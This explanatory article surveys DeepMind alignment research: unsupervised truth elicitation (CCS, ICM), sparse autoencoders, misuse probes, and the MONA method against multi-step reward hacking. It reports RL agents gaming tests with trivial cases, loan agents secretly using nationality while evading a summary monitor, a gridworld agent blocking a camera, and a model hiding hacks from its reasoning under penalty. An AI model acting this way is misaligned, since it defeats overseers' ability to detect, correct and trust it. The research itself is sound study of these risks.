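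In a companion post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reported a poll of five of the authors. They were more than 95% confident that CCS would not be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. Evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates would have changed their minds substantially.

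Varma sounded milder in the interview. He expected consistency checks and labels together to work "pretty well up to some point". Whenever a probe failed, researchers would collect better labels for that kind of case, so the probe would rarely have to generalise far. He was more pessimistic about stronger models, which would simulate more people and might use concepts too alien for a simple probe to pick out. He also wanted test beds, meaning models known to hold knowledge that their outputs conceal, because without them "it's easy to fool yourself".

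### The best case for doing without labels

The strongest later result came from a team that included Burns. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for a whole set of labels that make sense together. It scores a set as follows:

score = α × (sum of log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

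The first part, *mutual predictability*, is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests all the labels follow one concept. The second part rules out trivial solutions such as calling everything true. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, has the model label it based on the others, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it produced.

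Wen and colleagues cite the 2023 critique and present mutual predictability as their answer to it. The accuracies, in per cent, are impressive:

| Task | CCS probe | ICM | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdsourced) |

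ICM was also about 80% accurate at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for people. The team then used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant performed as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

In the paper's test with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. A more serious problem for finding latent knowledge is that false beliefs can also be coherent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical justification for such methods, in which coherence is the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and favours simple solutions, with simplicity measured by the pretrained model. This is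 a reason to trust coherent labels in general, but the model may predict a common misconception as easily as the truth.

Follow-up work also raised doubts about why ICM does well. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that showing the model a few examples with *random* labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved results by about ten percentage points, and the simple label-free methods did not match that gain. The researchers did not test ICM itself at that size.

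Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's labelling with the published code either. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also point out that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses the correct labels to decide which answers must agree, so the 90.9% partly reflects leaked information. A probe built on ICM's principle did about as well as CCS, so the large gap in the table may come more from prompting and fine-tuning than from a better way of recognising truth. A mentor of the follow-up project commented on the announcement *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* that they had at first found the method exciting but had become more sceptical that mutual predictability explained its results.

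The same group then built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). One updated the Alice experiment by adding a character who agrees with one of two solutions to a maths problem, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, which fits the 2023 claim that what these methods find depends on prominence. In another test, nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when prompted about factual accuracy.

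CCS did better than expected on maths, scoring as well or better when every solution in its training set was wrong. But no label-free method scored above 0.75 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at spotting malicious computer commands after training on almost entirely safe ones. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one.

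Canavan and colleagues also combined the CCS loss with labels from that easy task, which resembles Varma's idea of adding labels to consistency checks, but this did not reliably solve the problem. The experiment doesn't quite test his proposal, because he wanted new labels for the cases where a probe fails. The study also left out fine-tuning and replaced ICM with a similar method that needs less compute. The team warns in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the blog version of the work, that where nobody can check the answers, such a method may fail unnoticed until the failure is catastrophic.

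The 2023 critique's central point has held up well. Nobody has shown that label-free methods can identify what a model knows when something else is more prominent. These methods are more useful than the critique suggested, though, because they can draw out skills a model already has when the intended concept is the most prominent one.

### From one feature to a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find, in the same activations, all the features a model uses rather than just the one that represents truth. People then have to work out what each feature means.

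By the time of the 2024 interview, Varma was technical lead of DeepMind's SAE effort, though he described himself as very new to interpretability. He had become interested partly because of a remark by Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. As Varma recalled it, Olah said that if SAEs worked, the rest would be mostly an engineering problem. Filan thought a lot of science remained, and wanted evidence that the features correspond to understandable concepts and reflect the network itself, not just the data used to train the SAE. Varma agreed, but he thought SAEs offered a more direct path to the largest models than earlier techniques, which needed a lot of human labour.

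An SAE encodes a list of activations x as a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is an entry in the dictionary, a direction in the space of activations, and f gives the amount of each entry to add. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

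loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second keeps most features off, but it also penalises a feature for being strong. If a single feature of length 1 is present with strength 10, and λ is 2, the loss is (10 − f)² + 2f, which is lowest at f = 9. The SAE has found the right feature but systematically underestimates its strength, an error known as *shrinkage*.

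Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed a remedy after discussions with Lewis Smith, according to the contribution statement in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a paper Varma co-wrote. A Gated SAE separates the decision to use a feature from the estimate of its strength:

f = [1 if W_gate·x + b_gate > 0, otherwise 0] × ReLU(W_mag·x + b_mag)

The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer lowers the strength estimates. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction.

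A simpler design followed within months. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, with Varma among the co-authors, replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

Weak signals disappear, and anything above the threshold passes through at full strength. The penalty changes too. As *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which uses these SAEs, writes it, the loss is

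loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

In the example above, using the feature now adds 2 to the loss whatever its strength, so the best choice is f = 10 and the shrinkage is gone. Leaving out a feature of strength 1 adds only 1 to the loss, so the SAE drops it.

Counting active features makes training difficult because training follows slopes, and each feature's count jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore used an approximate slope near the jump, a technique called a straight-through estimator. On Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, JumpReLU SAEs gave more faithful reconstructions than Gated SAEs and another recent design at the same sparsity, and took about as much compute to train as basic SAEs.

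### Scaling up, and a disappointing test

DeepMind used the JumpReLU design for Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs it released in the summer of 2024 so that outside researchers could study them without training their own. The collection contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. This was the engineering work that had attracted Varma, and it met its technical goals.

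In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had tested whether SAE features were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe, trained directly on the model's labelled activations, was nearly perfect. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

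The team concluded that fundamental SAE research should have a lower priority. One task can't show that SAEs are useless, and they can still help researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for. But if SAEs had isolated the concepts the model uses, a handful of features should have been enough to recognise harmful intent. Late in 2025 the team described its new approach as pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing a problem that matters for safety, measuring progress on it, and trying the simplest method first.

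Google has since started using supervised probes to detect attempts to misuse Gemini, its main family of models. The probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. In an early 2026 paper, DeepMind researchers reported that existing probe designs often failed when they moved from short inputs to very long ones, and developed new designs to handle long inputs. Probes trained with labels had worked well in all the 2023 experiments, even those with distractors. People can label examples of misuse because they can recognise a harmful request, but they can't provide labels when a model knows something they don't.

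DeepMind continued some work on SAEs. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they imitate the computation of part of a model instead of reconstructing its activations. The collection has more than a trillion parameters in total.

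## MONA and the DeepMind team's plan

Probes and SAEs might reveal that a model is doing something its overseers would object to. Varma's next project aimed to prevent a system from learning such behaviour during training, even when the overseers can't recognise it.

Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching: they notice a bad behaviour, change the reward so that it no longer favours that behaviour, and train again. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that patching fails once nobody can tell that anything is wrong. They give the example of Move 37, played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange strategy that wins is a good one. But when the reward is flawed, a strange strategy with a high score might be brilliant or might exploit the flaw,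 and people may not be able to tell which.

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is a training method for that situation. Shah and Sebastian Farquhar developed the project's initial goals, and Farquhar led the team and wrote most of the paper. Varma was the technical lead, ran the shared engineering work across the project's strands, and was responsible for the research on the loan application environment, one of three test environments.

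### Rewards that arrive one step later

A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating needs only one step to hack its reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. An early step may gain nothing by itself but weaken the check that a later step has to pass.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. If rᵢ is the reward at step i, training favours the action that maximises

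rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises this instead:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens next. The system can still learn long plans despite the short-sighted training, provided the overseer can foresee their value. In practice, the team cut each recorded episode into single steps and trained on every step as though it were a complete episode.

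Take a system that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The program's reward is the share of those tests that it passes. With invented numbers and γ = 1, the two rules credit the test-writing step as follows:

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit under ordinary RL | Credit under MONA |
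|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives trivial tests an advantage of 0.4, all of it from the second step. Under MONA the advantage is zero, though the agent still learns to write programs that pass. But MONA doesn't penalise trivial tests, so if they scored slightly better at the first step, perhaps because they are easier to get right, the agent could drift towards them unless the overseer's approval also took test coverage into account.

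Farquhar and colleagues express the difference as a theorem about incentives. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it can gain by influencing the immediate result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not by influencing any later situation or reward. It may therefore still have a reason to mislead the overseer about that action. The theorem also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks, because the first step of one might happen to look good on its own merits.

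### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

For the coding environment, the team trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests, which a frozen copy of it graded for correctness, and then wrote a program. The team told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it otherwise coded too well for training to add much. The team believes this prompt affected the agents' learning in subtle ways.

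After about 500 training steps, the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one agent wrote tests with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agents earned less measured reward, but their programs did better on separate high-quality tests. Both kinds of agent had tried multi-step hacks during training, so a failure to discover them doesn't explain why the MONA agents avoided them. The ordinary agents tended to write narrower tests after only 300–400 steps, before the training curves clearly showed any hacking.

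Varma's loan environment represents a developer who monitors how a system explains its decisions. The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. That decision earned +1 and the other earned −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

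The ordinary agents scored above 0.4, although the monitor almost never found a mention of nationality. The team then changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, so nationality had been influencing their decisions. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the change hardly affected their scores.

To test whether this was a multi-step hack, the team gave the ordinary agents' summaries to a separate model without the loan training. Early on, that model did fairly well with them, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps. Later, the agents used their own summaries much better than the separate model did, which suggests that their two steps had come to depend on each other.

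The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, minus 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push in both and nearly double its reward.

In this small world, the team could vary the horizon, the number of steps of future reward that training takes into account. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box, while with long horizons it blocked the camera. When the team added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors some horizon gave strong performance without hacking. Training with MONA also corrected an agent that had started out always blocking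 the camera. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives rather than just keeping it from discovering the hack.

In the gridworld, the approval came from a simulated overseer that already knew how to do the task as intended. The result therefore shows what MONA can do when the overseer has good foresight, but it doesn't establish whether people could provide that foresight. Results were inconclusive in another environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude, but the agents only experimented with collusion before settling into the same competitive bidding as under MONA.

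### Where the approval comes from

Training a chatbot on human ratings of single replies is already short-sighted in MONA's sense, and the team considers it safer than training on the final outcome of a long task. MONA is more flexible because it can also use rewards from the environment and extend the horizon by a few steps before relying on approval.

The overseer could imagine completing the task themselves and approve only actions that would help them do so. This is among the safest options, but it limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. In the language-model experiments, the grader instead judged each action without seeing what the agent did next. At the other extreme, the overseer could let the agent finish and then use the final reward as approval, which would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

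The team tested an option close to that extreme in the loan environment. A frozen model decided each application from the agent's summary, and the team used the result as approval for the summary. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to rely on nationality, so the hack came back despite the one-step training.

A very accurate predictor can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer sets up a prediction market where traders bet on how well the agent's loan decisions will score. Traders who notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality will correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why it will score well. So approval has to depend on whether a trusted person can understand the plan and expects good results from it, rather than on a forecast of the score.

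### What MONA costs

MONA agents will almost always earn less measured reward than agents trained in the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each situation, a MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. It could therefore surpass people, but it would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose value surprised people. The team advises against using MONA on current systems, for which better monitoring should be enough. They developed it for much more capable systems, whose hacks people may be unable to detect.

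MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding environment, an agent could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. Designers have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people. The team says that MONA doesn't directly address goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback is correct but the system learns a different goal.

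*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the gridworld's ideal overseer with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to be intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be hacking, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval. In DeepMind's released data, the hacking rate was 91.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0% for MONA, whose agents behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

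That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiments, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. Heath acknowledges that an agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to hack. The learned overseer also needed examples of hacking to train on, whereas MONA's main attraction is that nobody has to recognise the hack. The experiment shows how much MONA's performance depends on good approval, but not whether a realistic overseer could provide it.

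### Reasons a model leaves out

In one loan experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned more reward for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still used nationality and didn't mention it in the summary.

The team suspects that the model already had a strong tendency not to mention nationality, probably because of earlier safety training. It would then rarely have tried mentioning nationality, which was now rewarded. That explanation is speculative, but the accident shows that a model can leave out its real reasons even when it isn't penalized for stating them. The accident also weakens the original loan result as evidence that monitoring *causes* a model to conceal its reasons.

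Google's later *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a penalty can have this effect. It describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before or while answering. The model's use of words related to reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty is the likely cause.

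Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the finding and adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control its chain of thought. MONA wouldn't necessarily help, because a penalty on the reasoning and a reward for the answer still act together if the model writes both in the same step.

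### The plan, and the turn to production

In April 2025 the team published its overall strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Varma co-authored. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The plan focuses on deliberate misuse and on misalignment, and identifies specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two sources of misalignment.

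The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model to have the right goals, partly through amplified oversight, which helps people judge the work of systems more capable than they are. The second is to use monitoring and restricted access to stop a misaligned model from causing serious harm if the training fails. Interpretability can support both.

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list MONA under amplified oversight, but as an alternative to the team's usual approach. Most work in this area tries to make the overseer better at judging a strong system, while MONA limits the system to plans whose benefits the overseer can already recognise. The team's amplified oversight work now focuses mainly on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the flaws. Most of its recent debate experiments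 remain unpublished. In a related study of fact-checking, the team found that AI-generated evidence helped human raters a lot, but that adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much.

In the summary, Shah and Farquhar also defend monitoring the chain of thought. They argue that models often leave out their real reasons on easy tasks because they can reach the answer without writing much down. On tasks that need long reasoning, a model has to use the chain of thought, so the relevant information should be there. A loan decision looks like an easy task in this sense, so the loan results may not count against monitoring on harder tasks. But the MONA team had already noted that it was unclear what happens when a model needs to write out its reasoning but also has a strong tendency not to state part of it. The team is developing other controls in case reasoning stops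 being readable, and has helped build monitors for the AI agents that Google uses internally.

The largest change since 2024 is that the team works more closely with Google's products. It used to prefer ideas that might scale to systems far beyond human ability, and it avoided Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now write that the team is "fully in the midgame". They expect that systems capable of greatly speeding up AI research will resemble today's models closely enough for alignment methods to carry over. Decisions made now may also shape later models, and if progress is very fast, the next few versions of Gemini may be the systems that speed up AI research.

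A newer area called Deep Alignment develops methods that should generalise to future systems and puts them into Gemini's training. Interpretability work has shifted similarly, from SAEs to probes that help detect misuse. MONA fits the earlier approach better, since its developers recommended it for future systems and Shah and Farquhar report no use of it in production.

One early finding may also have made changes to reinforcement learning less urgent. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning on example responses, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They hadn't expected this and caution that it may not apply to other models or future versions of Gemini.
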